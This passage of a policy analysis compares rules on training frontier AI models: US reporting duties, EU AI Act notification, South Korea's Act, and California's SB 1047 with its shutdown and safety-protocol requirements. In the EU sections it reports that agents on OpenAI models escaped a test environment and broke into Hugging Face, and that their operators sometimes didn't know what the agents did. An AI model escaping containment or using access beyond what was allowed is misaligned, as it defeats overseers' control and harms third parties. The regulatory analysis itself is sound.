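Some opposition came from the industry that would have had to identify its customers. The i2Coalition (2024), which represents internet infrastructure companies, warned that the proposal would harm businesses, users' privacy and national security. ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024) supported the aim of keeping foreign attackers off American clouds but argued that the proposed methods would not work. In a consultation held before the AI provisions existed, some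 respondents had told the department that attackers would evade identity checks and that foreign customers might move to providers elsewhere.

Feldgoise and Dohmen, in *Comment on BIS Request for Comment*, supported the identity checks but advised the bureau to delay the AI reports until allies agreed to adopt complementary rules. This is a serious objection to acting alone, because a foreign developer that didn't want the US government to know its plans could look for a cluster in a country without such a rule, and the American provider would lose the contract. The objection would be weaker if American companies controlled nearly all the suitable clusters.

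### What survived the revocation

On 26 January 2024, two days before the deadline in Executive Order 14110, the Bureau of Industry and Security issued a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning potential dual-use foundation models. The bureau's *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024) calls the survey a pilot. The bureau had already collected information through the survey when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

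The proposed rule did not include the number of companies that had answered the survey or any of their answers. Under Section 705, the government cannot disclose answers that a company asks to keep confidential unless the President determines that withholding them would harm the national defence. This makes it hard for outsiders to judge whether the government learned anything useful about planned runs from the survey.

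The quarterly rule was still a proposal in November 2024, according to AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models*, and no final version appears to have followed. AGORA also listed the cloud rule as a proposal in March 2025. That rule's identity checks were based on Trump's 2021 order as well as Biden's, so the department could have pursued them without the AI reports.

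Developers no longer appear to have a standing federal duty to report planned training runs. Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, covered in a later section, applies when a model is released. But revoking Executive Order 14110 did not repeal section 705, so while that section remains in force, a president could order another survey of developers' plans without new legislation.

Most of the Defense Production Act expires unless Congress renews it. As of August 2026, the Congressional Research Service gave the expiry date as 30 September 2026 and described a bill that would extend the Act by five years. Congress seems to have extended it, since Trump used the Act to support oil production on 22 October (The Straits Times, *Trump invokes Cold War-era Defense Production Act for oil production, refining*). Section 705, by its own wording, lasts for two years after the rest of the Act ends. However,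 the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) does not list it among the provisions exempt from expiry, so a company might dispute a demand for information made after a lapse.

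## Reporting that a model will cross a threshold: the EU AI Act

Unlike the American duty to report a planned training run, which ended when a new president revoked the order behind it, the EU's version is in a statute, the AI Act, that only the EU's legislators can repeal. Under Article 52, a developer has two weeks to notify the European Commission after learning that a model will cross the Act's compute threshold of 10^25 FLOP, but does not have to wait for a reply. The duty has applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce it since 2 August 2026.

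### Which models present "systemic risk"

Crossing the threshold puts a model in a stricter legal class, "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". The Act defines systemic risk as a risk that is specific to the most capable models and has a significant impact on the EU market, either because of a model's reach or because of harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

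Under Article 51, a model belongs to this class if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that any model above the compute threshold has them. The European Commission can also designate a model, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel of independent experts. Its criteria, according to a Commission Q&A, include capability evaluations, the number of users and access to tools. These mostly describe a finished model, so the Commission is unlikely to designate one before training.

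### When the two weeks begin

The duty falls on the "provider", the Act's term for whoever develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the market. According to the European Commission's *Article 52*, the provider must notify the Commission "without delay", and within two weeks after the threshold "is met or it becomes known that it will be met".

The legislators explained the second half of that phrase in a recital, an introductory passage that helps courts interpret an EU law but creates no duties itself. *Recital 112*, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, explains that providers plan their training runs and so can know "before the training is completed" that a model will cross the threshold. The notice lets the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, anticipate what is coming to the market and start talking to the provider. According to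 the recital, this is especially important for models whose weights the developer plans to publish, because compliance may be harder to secure after publication.

In its guidelines, the European Commission expects providers to estimate a model's total training compute before the main training run starts, rather than partway through, because they plan the run beforehand. If the estimate is above the threshold, they have two weeks to notify the Commission. The guidelines also require less certainty, so notice may be due once a provider can reasonably foresee that its model is reasonably likely to meet the threshold.

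A developer could object that it doesn't know a run will reach 10^25 FLOP until the run does, because runs fail and budgets change. The objection has some force for a run planned to finish just above the threshold. It is weak for the invented run, which crosses the threshold on day 5 of 100, because the developer would have to abandon the run before then to stay below. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can give an authoritative answer.

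The latest date for the notice depends on when the developer learns how large the run will be.

| When the developer learns that the model will cross | Latest day for notice | Training compute by then |
|---|---|---|
| Day −120, when it commits capacity for a run of known size | −106 | 0 |
| Day −1, because it fixes the size only on the eve of training | 13 | 2.6×10^25 FLOP |
| Day 5, because it planned a smaller run and extended it | 19 | 3.8×10^25 FLOP |

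The hypothetical developer already has its plan on day −120, so its EU deadline is day −106. Under the proposed American rule, the first notice would have come 58 days later, on day −48, because that rule used fixed quarterly dates. The EU deadline runs from when the developer knows its model will cross the threshold, which gives more warning but is harder for an outsider to check. To prove that a notice was late, the Commission would need evidence of what the developer had planned and when.

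The notice can be very short. It must contain the information needed to show that the model meets the requirement. According to the Commission's guidelines, this means in particular the estimated compute, to two significant figures, and a description of how the provider estimated it. The hypothetical developer would report 2.0×10^26 FLOP and explain its arithmetic. In the guidelines, the Commission doesn't ask for the run's location, its security measures or the developer's plans for testing, so it learns early that a large run is coming but little else about it.

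### Arguing that a model is harmless, and failing to notify

The provider can argue in its notification that its model, although above the threshold, exceptionally presents no systemic risk, but it bears the burden of proof. Before training there are no test results, so the European Commission accepts forecasts of benchmark scores, for example from scaling analyses, which extrapolate from smaller models. The Commission strongly advises providers to add details such as the model's architecture, number of parameters and training data. A provider that contests the classification would therefore tell the Commission far more about a planned training run than one that accepts it.

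A provider can't avoid the classification by promising to make a dangerous model refuse dangerous requests, because the guidelines treat such safeguards as a way to manage the risk, not as proof that it is absent. The Commission also considers how far the compute exceeds the threshold, which would count against the hypothetical run because it uses 20 times the threshold amount.

Before rejecting an argument for exemption, the Commission sends the provider a draft decision and hears its reply. Article 52 sets no deadline for the decision, and the provider's duties continue in the meantime, so a slow decision doesn't delay training. If the Commission accepts the argument, the provider must notify it again when the facts behind the decision change substantially. The Commission can turn a provider down only at this point in the procedure, and a rejection confirms that the stricter duties apply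 but doesn't block training.

A company gains little by not reporting a model. If the Commission discovers an unreported model above the threshold, it can designate the model and fine the provider, and the stricter duties apply from the moment the model met the condition. When the Commission instead designates a model under its wider criteria, the duties begin when it informs the provider. The provider can ask for a reassessment after six months but must give new reasons.

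### A model that nobody releases in the EU

If the invented developer is a Californian company that trains its model and never releases it in the EU, the text of the Act suggests that it has no obligations. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that, after this year's amendments, the Act still applies to those "placing on the market general-purpose AI models in the Union". The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, a guide from an association of privacy professionals, adds that Article 2(8) excludes the same activities from the Act's scope, and concludes that the Act regulates only models on the EU market.

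Taken literally, this would mean no developer would have to give notice before release, since every model is in development until then. The words "it becomes known that it will be met" would apply to almost nothing except a model already on sale that its provider planned to train further. Notice would also come too late to help the AI Office anticipate new models, which is the recital's aim. A court would probably look for a reading that gives the quoted words some effect.

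Under the European Commission's reading, the duty to notify depends on what the developer intends to do with the model. When the duties began on 2 August 2025, the Commission expected notice within two weeks from anyone who had trained, was training or was planning to train a systemic-risk model "with a view to placing the model on the market". Its *General FAQ* similarly refers to models "to be placed on the EU market". A developer must therefore notify before training if it plans to release the model in the EU, but apparently need not if it has no such plan. The table applies this reading to the invented run. The third and fifth rows are inferences that no court has tested.

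| The developer's plan on day −120 | Notice to the Commission |
|---|---|
| Release in the EU on day 200 | By day −106 |
| Release elsewhere, clearly excluding distribution and use in the EU | None; a firm that builds the model into an EU product anyway becomes the provider |
| Internal use to run a service sold in the EU | By day −106, because the Commission counts this as placing on the market |
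| Research use outside the EU only | Apparently none |
| No decision until day 150, when it chooses an EU release | By about day 164, 64 days after the training run ends |

The last case is the most troubling for a law meant to give early warning. A company may not know whether it will sell a model until it has seen what the model can do, or it may falsely claim not to know. Either way, the Commission might not learn of the model until its developer has used it internally for weeks.

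The rules on internal use narrow the gap somewhat. The guidelines treat a model as placed on the market if the company uses it for internal processes that are essential to a product or service for others, or that affect the rights of people in the EU. This might cover a model that a company uses only internally, to train cheaper models for European customers, though the guidelines do not discuss that case. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) went further and said that the exception for purely internal processes does not cover systemic-risk models, at least where the provider has built the model into an AI system and put that system into service. On that view, a developer whose staff in Dublin start using such a system on day 110 might place the model on the EU market that day. If all the staff work in California, the company seems to have supplied nothing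 in the EU.

In July 2026, agents running on two OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that some lawyers think the Act doesn't cover models still being tested. A Commission official replied that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that the Act applies if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market.

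This is hard to reconcile with the guidelines, under which a model's lifecycle starts at the beginning of the main pre-training run and companies are expected to give notice even earlier. Perhaps the official meant only that the Commission will not police how companies run their tests. The second half of the statement also goes beyond the text of the Act, which defines making a model available as supplying it "in the course of a commercial activity". A model that escapes from a test has not been supplied to anyone. *Punto Informatico* expects this interpretation could lead to the first court battles between the Commission and the companies.

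### The duties that follow the notice

The Commission's FAQ summarises the four duties that Article 55 adds for providers of systemic-risk models. Providers must evaluate the model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses; assess and mitigate systemic risks; report serious incidents; and protect the model and the hardware it runs on. Springlex's *Article 55 Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* shows that these risks include those stemming from a model's development, so the duties cover more than what customers do with it.

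Providers can demonstrate compliance through the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document from July 2025 that adds its own deadlines. A signatory writes a safety protocol, called a Safety and Security Framework, which sets out how it will test its models, which risks it will not accept and what it will do about them. The signatory must confirm the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission, and send the AI Office a copy within five business days of confirming it. It must also give the AI Office a Model Report, which applies the framework to one model and justifies releasing it. The report is due by the time the model reaches the market, though a provider acting in good faith can submit an interim version and finish the full one up to 15 business days later.

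On the invented calendar, for an EU release, the duties fall as follows.

| Day | What the developer owes |
|---|---|
| −106 | Notice to the Commission |
| −78 | A confirmed framework, if it has signed the Code |
| 0 | Continuous risk assessment, as the Commission reads the Act |
| 5 | The Article 55 duties beyond dispute, because the model has crossed the threshold |
| 200 | The Model Report, technical documentation, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data |

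The company gives notice more than three months before the resulting duties take effect. Until then, the European Commission relies on persuasion, and its guidelines encourage "close informal cooperation" during training. The Code's framework is the only substantial document due before day 0. A company that has already notified the Commission of an earlier model will normally have a framework, so it may only need to update it for the new run.

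*Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the Code's signatories. X signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta did not sign. Under the guidelines, a company that has not signed the Code must show by other means that it complies, for instance by comparing its measures with the Code's, and can expect more requests for information and model access.

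None of these duties lets the Commission refuse a training run, so a developer that has sent its notice can start training without waiting for a reply. The Commission's powers are to request information, evaluate models, impose fines, and request measures from providers, including mitigating a risk and recalling a model from the market. Since Article 55 covers risks from development, the Commission might try to use a mitigation request to have a developer pause a run that had become dangerous. But that would be an intervention in a particular run, based on evidence about its risks.

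### Enforcement since August 2026

For the first year the Commission could not compel anyone to comply. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that by May 2026 the Commission had held four or five meetings with Anthropic about Claude Mythos, which the company had released only to selected partners, but still had no access to the model. Britain's AI Security Institute had tested it directly. A notice under Article 52 would not have provided access, because it gives the Commission a compute figure rather than a way to examine the model.

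Since 2 August 2026, a provider that denies the Commission access for an evaluation risks a fine. According to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, the maximum is 3% of annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also fine providers for intentional or negligent breaches of the Act, including a missed notice, and for misleading answers or ignored requests for measures. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could owe up to €600 million, far more than the Defense Production Act's $10,000. For a new company with turnover below €500 million, the maximum is €15 million, which is small compared with the cost of a leading model.

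The Commission sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets. One covered safety, security, external testing and the monitoring of models on the market. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* adds that providers of systemic-risk models received extra questions about Article 55. The AI Office also opened a whistleblower channel, which could matter for Article 52 because a company's own staff are the people most likely to know about a planned training run it has not reported.

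The Commission has since given much of its attention to incidents during testing. Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026) cites officials who said that OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission about their incidents before the public learned of them. On 6 November the Commission sent both companies further questions, including how many incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, acknowledged in ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press. She also said the companies sometimes didn't know what their own agents were doing. She described formal investigations as a possible next step, although some outlets had already reported one in October.

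Nothing in these accounts suggests that the Commission has asked about planned training runs or penalised a late notice. Outsiders have no good way to tell whether developers notify before training, as the guidelines expect, or much later. Article 52 requires the Commission to publish and update a list of systemic-risk models, subject to trade secret protection, but the Commission does not appear to have published one. Even a complete list would not have to show when each provider sent its notice.

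### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, also uses cumulative training compute to identify large models, but unlike the EU's Act, it doesn't require early notice. Article 32 applies to AI systems whose training compute has reached 10^26 FLOP, a threshold set by decree. Their operators must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's lifecycle, maintain a system for monitoring and responding to safety incidents, and submit the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. Because the article applies only once that compute has been used, it would cover the invented developer from day 50 at the earliest, halfway through training. The developer might then have to assess risks from earlier stages, since the duty covers the whole lifecycle, but it wouldn't have to notify the ministry before training begins, and it wouldn't need a permit.

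## A safety plan and a shutdown capability before training: California's SB 1047

The final text of California's SB 1047 would have required a developer to secure its systems, build a way to shut the model down and write a safety protocol before starting a large training run. The EU's notification rule does not require developers to prepare for a training run that goes wrong.

Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced the bill on 7 February 2024. The version history of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) lists ten amended texts before both houses passed the bill at the end of August. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later, so its duties never took effect. The spring version exempted a developer from most of the duties if it concluded, before training, that its model would be harmless. The final version dropped this exemption.

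### The spring version and its limited duty exemption

The 16 April text of SB 1047 let a developer decide before training whether its model qualified for a "limited duty exemption". To claim one, the developer had to be able to "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model would have a hazardous capability or come close to having one. The developer also had to allow for a safety margin and for possible changes to the model after training.

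A hazardous capability was an ability to help cause certain harms that would be significantly harder to cause without such a model. The harms were mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure; at least $500 million of damage by a model acting autonomously in ways that would be criminal for a human; and threats of similar severity. An ability counted even if it appeared only after outside experts had fine-tuned the model to reveal it.

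The bill gave developers one way to apply this test to a model that did not exist yet, by comparing it with an existing one. The planned model qualified if it would score lower than the existing model on all the relevant benchmarks and have no greater general capability. The existing model had to either have an exemption already or be outside the bill's scope and "manifestly" lack hazardous capabilities. This suited a company using a lot of computation to train a model of unremarkable capability, but a company trying to build the most capable model in the world had no safe model to compare it with. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) put the training compute of the most advanced models of the time at roughly a tenth of the bill's 10^26 threshold. The hypothetical training run would have used about 20 times as much compute as those models,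 so its developer could probably not have used the comparison.

A developer that claimed the exemption had to certify its reasons, under penalty of perjury, to a new state office called the Frontier Model Division. The April text gave the division no power to reject a certification but let it advise the Attorney General about possible violations.

A developer that wrongly claimed the exemption in good faith remained in compliance if it reported the error within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model until it had met the duties it had skipped. For the invented run, the deadline would have been day 130. But an exempt developer had no duty to test its finished model, so it might not have noticed the error by then. The weights would also have existed for weeks without the protections the bill required of other developers.

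If the developer had overlooked a reasonably foreseeable risk, the exemption did not relieve it of its duties. A risk was foreseeable if another developer of a comparable model, or a body such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology, had identified it by the time the model was released. A developer could therefore have made a sensible prediction before training and lost its exemption because a competitor discovered a new danger before the model's release.

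The civil penalty was up to 10% of the cost of developing the model, excluding labour, for a first violation and up to 30% for later violations. Under the April text, this penalty could apply even if no harm occurred. A court could also order the developer to delete the model, but only in response to harm or an imminent threat to public safety. According to the *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, the criminal penalty was for intentional lying, so an honest mistake would not have been perjury.

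The April text required a developer without an exemption to make much the same preparations as the final version did. It also required the developer to refrain from training if there remained an unreasonable risk that a person, or the model itself, could use the model's hazardous capabilities to cause one of the listed harms. The developer would have judged this risk itself. This provision came closer than any other in either text to prohibiting a training run.

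### Why lawmakers deleted the exemption

The exemption was still in the bill when the Senate passed it on 21 May, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Passed Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal* describes an amendment that relaxed the test, requiring a developer to "provide reasonable assurance" that the model lacked hazardous capabilities rather than to rule them out.

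This did not satisfy the California Chamber of Commerce. In a passage that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted in June, the chamber called the exemption a "perpetual catch-22" because a developer had to test a model to know whether it qualified, but could not train the model until it knew. The chamber exaggerated when it concluded that the bill prevented companies from training frontier models altogether, since a developer without the exemption could still train its model if it met the other duties. But the chamber was right that the most ambitious developers could rarely have used the exemption honestly.

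The committee agreed with the chamber that it was confusing to ask for this assessment before the model existed, and removed the exemption. It also reasoned that the bill assumed models above a certain size were inherently risky, so it made little sense to free some of them from every duty because their developers expected them to be safe. Without the exemption, no developer of a covered model, including the chamber's members, could have avoided the bill's duties.

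### What the final version required before training

The California Legislature's final text listed what a developer had to do "before beginning to initially train a covered model". It had to protect the model against unauthorised access, misuse and unsafe modification, including by sophisticated attackers. It had to be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown". It also had to put into effect a written safety protocol, which had to

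- specify protections and procedures that, if they worked, would meet the developer's duty to take reasonable care not to produce a model posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm;
- state its requirements objectively, and in enough detail for an outsider to check whether the developer had followed them;
- identify a procedure for testing whether the model, or modified copies of it, posed such a risk;
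- describe how the tests would assess the effect of changes made after training;
- describe how the tests would address the possibility that someone could use the model to make dangerous modifications or to create another covered model;
- explain how the developer would meet its obligations under the law;
- explain how it would implement the required safeguards;
- describe the conditions under which it would carry out a full shutdown;
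- set out how it could change the protocol.

The definition of "critical harm" covered much the same harms as the spring version. It excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, so a developer would not have been responsible for harm from a model that repeated a widely available chemistry textbook.

The developer had to name senior staff responsible for making sure that employees and contractors followed the protocol as written. It had to publish the protocol and send a copy to the Attorney General. It could redact both versions to protect public safety, trade secrets or legally confidential information, but the Attorney General could demand the full text. The April version of the bill did not require publication, but by default it would have given the government more of the protocol, through the Frontier Model Division.

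Some items on the list could not have been finished before training. For instance, the developer had to review the protocol every year and keep a copy until five years after the model was last available to the public. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* accordingly describes the list as duties "prior to and during training".

The remaining duties applied before the developer used the model for anything other than training, evaluation or legal compliance, or made it available for commercial or public use. The developer had to assess whether the model was reasonably capable of causing a critical harm and record its tests in enough detail for others to repeat them. It also had to take reasonable care to add safeguards and to ensure that people could attribute the model's actions to that model. The bill prohibited such use or release if the model still posed an unreasonable risk of critical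 harm. It no longer contained the spring version's instruction not to train such a model.

Ordinary internal use therefore triggered these duties too. On a literal reading, using the model to help build its successor also triggered them, because the exception covered only work on the model itself.

### What "full shutdown" meant

The final text defined full shutdown as "the cessation of operation" of the training of a covered model, a covered model controlled by a developer, and all derivatives of a covered model controlled by the developer. The bill required the developer to be able to carry out a full shutdown, but did not name any event that would require one. It left the developer to set the conditions for a shutdown in its protocol, which the developer then had to follow.

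A shutdown during training would have been fairly simple. If the developer in the hypothetical run shut down on day 50, it would stop its chips and keep the saved weights, since ceasing to operate a model does not mean deleting it. No customers would lose a service. The bill did not set a waiting period or require anyone's consent before training resumed, so the developer could have restarted the next day if its protocol allowed it.

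After the release of a model's weights, the developer could have shut down its own copies but not those on other people's computers. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* confirms that the full shutdown requirement did not extend to those other copies because the developer would not control them. The same would presumably have been true of stolen weights, which is one reason the bill paired the shutdown duty with cybersecurity. A copy on a business partner's servers is a harder case, because the developer might control it through a contract but not physically, and the bill did not define "controlled".

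Lawmakers had narrowed the definition. The April version covered all copies and derivatives on any computer or storage device in the custody, control or possession of "a person", which could be read to mean anyone. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that developers would have to build shutdown into the models, which would make them harder to publish. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection rewrote the definition so that a developer could build the capability into the hardware that trains or runs a model. It also excluded derivatives outside the developer's control, and a later amendment applied the same limit to the original model. These changes answered the objection, but they meant that no one could recall an open model that turned out to be dangerous, so a developer planning to publish weights would have needed to discover the danger before release.

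Suppose instead that the developer keeps the weights and sells access to a model that a hospital, an electricity company and a large online shop all use. A full shutdown would cut off all three. The bill required the developer to consider, "as appropriate", the risk that a shutdown would disrupt critical infrastructure, which it defined as systems whose loss would have a debilitating effect on security, the economy, public health or safety in California. This definition would cover the electricity company and probably the hospital, but probably not the shop. The bill did not require advance warning to customers or a backup service. A careful developer would have had to plan for both in its protocol, since a company that cannot switch off a model without endangering patients may hesitate to do so in an emergency.

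Operators of large computing clusters would also have had to be able to promptly shut down any resources a customer was using to train or run models, if the customer was using enough computing power to train a covered model. If a developer rented its chips, both the developer and the cluster operator would therefore have been able to stop a training run.

### A duty to prepare, not a licence

Nobody in government had to approve the protocol. The developer could start training once it had sent the protocol to the Attorney General. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection said in June that the bill "does not create a state-sponsored licensing regime". The sponsors' *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?* likewise said that developers would assess for themselves whether a model was safe to deploy and need not wait for any agency's approval. The Board of Frontier Models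 created in the final text would have approved regulations and guidance, not individual plans or models.

The bill came closest to requiring approval in its June version. From 2028, a developer would have needed a certificate of compliance from an accredited private auditor before using or releasing a model. The certificate would have acted as a licence, though at the end of training instead of the beginning. The final text replaced it with a yearly audit starting in 2026, but the result did not determine whether the developer could proceed.

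The Attorney General could still have sued before any harm occurred. If the invented developer had started training without a protocol, it would have violated the bill on day 0, but the state could have collected a civil penalty only if the violation caused harm or posed an imminent risk or threat to public safety. The maximum penalty was 10% of the market cost of the model's training compute for a first violation and 30% for later ones. At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, the invented run costs about $278 million, so the limits would be about $28 million and $83 million. The Attorney General would have struggled to show that a model ten days into training posed an imminent threat merely because a document was missing.

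An injunction was the more useful power at this stage. The final text let the Attorney General ask a court for one, and did not mention harm as a condition. In *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, written for one of the bill's sponsors, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Calvin explains that California courts grant injunctions only against wrongful acts that threaten irreparable injury, a bar he calls "high but reachable when truly necessary". A judge might have stopped a training run if the developer had no working security and early tests showed that the model could help make a weapon, but would have been less likely to stop one because the developer's safety protocol was vague.

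The Attorney General would also have had to learn of the problem. The bill did not require a developer to report when a training run would start or how large it would be, and the protocol sent to the Attorney General could omit both. Employees were the most likely source of this information. The bill protected employees who told the Attorney General about a violation, or about a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm even if the company had broken no law.

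### The final version on the invented calendar

| Day | What the final text required |
|---|---|
| −120 | If the developer rents part of a large cluster, the operator identifies it and assesses whether it intends to train a covered model |
| By 0 | The developer has its cybersecurity, shutdown capability and protocol in place, publishes the redacted protocol and sends it to the Attorney General |
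| 0 to 100 | The developer follows its protocol and reports safety incidents, such as theft of the weights, within 72 hours |
| By 110 | Before staff use the model for ordinary work, the developer assesses it, records the tests and adds safeguards |
| 140 | The developer's statement of compliance is due |
| 200 | The developer may release the model if it poses no unreasonable risk of critical harm |

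A data centre that held only the invented developer's chips would have had no duty to check its customer, because the bill set the same minimum cluster speed as Executive Order 14110, and those chips fall below it. It is also unclear when the developer's duty to report incidents would have begun. The invented model would not pass the bill's compute threshold until day 50, so the developer might have argued that a theft on day 30 did not involve a covered model.

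The statement of compliance would have been the first document to give the Attorney General information about the actual model. The chief technology officer, or somebody more senior, had to sign it. It had to assess the harms that the model might cause and the risk that the protocol would fail to prevent them. It was due 30 days after the model's first ordinary use. The hypothetical developer began using its model internally on day 110, so the statement would have been due on day 140, 60 days before release. If the developer had only tested the model until its release on day 200, the statement would not have been due until day 230, 30 days after release.

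### Could a developer plan its tests before training?

The April text required the protocol to identify "specific tests and test results" that would be sufficient to rule out a hazardous capability, in enough detail for others to repeat the tests. In a letter of 23 July to the Assembly's appropriations committee, Anthropic (2024) objected that a training run may last several months, and that describing every later test comprehensively and reproducibly before the run began was impractical. It added that developers were still learning how to test such models, and that a rigid law could lock the industry into poor practices.

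The sponsors accepted this. As Calvin explains, the August amendments moved the requirement to record specific tests from before training to before deployment, because testing is iterative. Under the final text, the developer had to identify only a testing *procedure* before training. This was a sensible compromise, since a developer can decide how often to test whether the model can help with biological weapons, and who may stop the run, before it knows every question in the test. But the change made it easier to meet the requirement with general promises, so an auditor reading the plan at the start of training would have had less to check than under the spring version.

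Anthropic warned that the bill might create another catch-22 by preventing outsiders from testing a model until the developer had tested it. The final text reduced this problem by allowing "reasonable evaluation" before the later duties applied.

### Should the state act before harm occurs?

Anthropic objected mainly to what it called "pre-harm enforcement". The version of the bill it criticised let the state seek large penalties from a company with an inadequate protocol even if nothing had gone wrong. Anthropic argued that nobody yet knew the best practices well enough to enforce them. As evidence, it said that its leaders, including the chief executive, had spent months writing a voluntary safety policy, and the company still found many ambiguities when it first applied the policy to a product. It warned that a new state agency with no experience of building such models might require measures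 that were burdensome, ineffective or both.

Anthropic proposed that the law require each developer to publish a protocol but let the developer decide its content. If a poor protocol materially contributed to a catastrophe, the developer would share liability. Before any catastrophe, the state would act only against imminent catastrophic risks and against companies that had no protocol, failed to implement the one they had, or lied about it.

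This approach is weak because it depends on companies fearing a lawsuit after the event. If a model contributed to mass casualties, the damages could exceed everything the company owned, and it would have no financial reason to guard against losses beyond that point. Anthropic acknowledged in the letter that the private sector lacks adequate incentives to manage these risks. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted the Center for New American Security's view that waiting for concrete harm would almost certainly mean regulating too late. Anthropic's evidence is more persuasive about the content of protocols than about the need to have one before training. Anthropic also reported in the letter that it had applied its policy to two major launches and found it effective and a reasonable burden for any company able to train a covered model.

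The August amendments gave Anthropic much of what it had asked for. According to Calvin, they limited civil penalties against developers to violations that caused harm or an imminent risk, and removed the Frontier Model Division and the penalty of perjury. They also changed the standard in the protocol from "reasonable assurance" that a model would be safe to "reasonable care", the usual standard in negligence cases. The quality of a developer's protocol and how faithfully the developer had followed it became relevant to whether it had taken reasonable care.

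On one point, lawmakers weakened enforcement more than Anthropic had proposed. Anthropic would have kept enforcement against a company that had no protocol. Under the final text, the Attorney General could seek a court order against such a company, but no civil penalty unless there was harm or an imminent risk. But the final text still prescribed the protocol's contents, which Anthropic had wanted to leave to developers. West Hawaii Today's *Gavin Newsom vetoes California’s contentious AI safety bill* (2024) quotes one AI company that came to view the bill more favourably but still found parts of it "concerning or ambiguous".

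Opponents also worried about the burden on small companies. Wiener replied that the bill's cost thresholds would exempt most start-ups. The committee thought the requirements were "not onerous" for the companies that were covered, as they broadly matched what those companies already claimed to do. *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, by the blogger thezvi, similarly describes most of the bill's safeguards as a duty to have a policy, disclose it and follow it. These points are a fair answer on cost, but they also suggest that the bill would have changed little at companies with good policies. Its main effect would have been on a company that had no policy or was tempted to abandon one while racing competitors.

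### The veto

The governor did not object to imposing duties on developers before training as such. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, dated 29 September, Newsom (2024) agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and wrote that "safety protocols must be adopted". He also rejected the argument that the state had no role in regulating risks to national security.

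Newsom argued that by covering only the largest and most expensive models, the bill could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might prove equally or more dangerous. This is a real limitation of compute thresholds, but it is less convincing as a reason for a veto, since leaving every model unregulated does not protect the public from the small ones. The argument supports adding a second test for dangerous small models, like the performance test in the spring version of the bill, but such a test would have been harder to apply before training.

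Newsom also objected that the bill did not account for whether a system operated in a high-risk environment, made critical decisions or used sensitive data. It applied strict standards, he wrote, to "even the most basic functions" if a large system performed them. He did not discuss what this criticism implies for timing. A developer often does not know before training which hospitals, banks or shops will use its model, so a law based on the setting can hardly take effect until somebody deploys the model there. The setting also matters less for the harms in SB 1047, because a model that can help someone make a biological weapon is dangerous even in an ordinary chat window. And the bill's duties applied once to each model, so a developer would not have had to write a new protocol for each new basic use.

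Newsom's last reason was that the bill was "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". He wanted rules that were based on evidence and could keep pace with the technology, and he pointed to the federal government's work on safety guidance and his own agencies' studies of threats to infrastructure. The bill could partly adapt, since a state agency would have updated its compute thresholds every year and issued new guidance. But as far as its sponsors knew, nobody in 2024 had trained a model above the threshold, so lawmakers had no direct evidence of what such a model could do. With the veto, Newsom announced an analysis of leading models' risks and capabilities, led by academics including the AI scholar and entrepreneur Fei-Fei Li.

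## State laws after SB 1047: California, New York and Illinois

The working group that Newsom set up after vetoing SB 1047 in September 2024 published its report in June 2025, and Scott Wiener used its recommendations to write a narrower bill, SB 53. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and his press release called it the first frontier AI safety law in the nation (quoted in Morrison Foerster, 2025). The law took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's governor signed that state's RAISE Act in December 2025 and three months later replaced it with a text modelled largely on SB 53. Neither law now contains anything like SB 1047's list of steps that developers would have had to complete before training.

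### Whom SB 53 covers, and from which day

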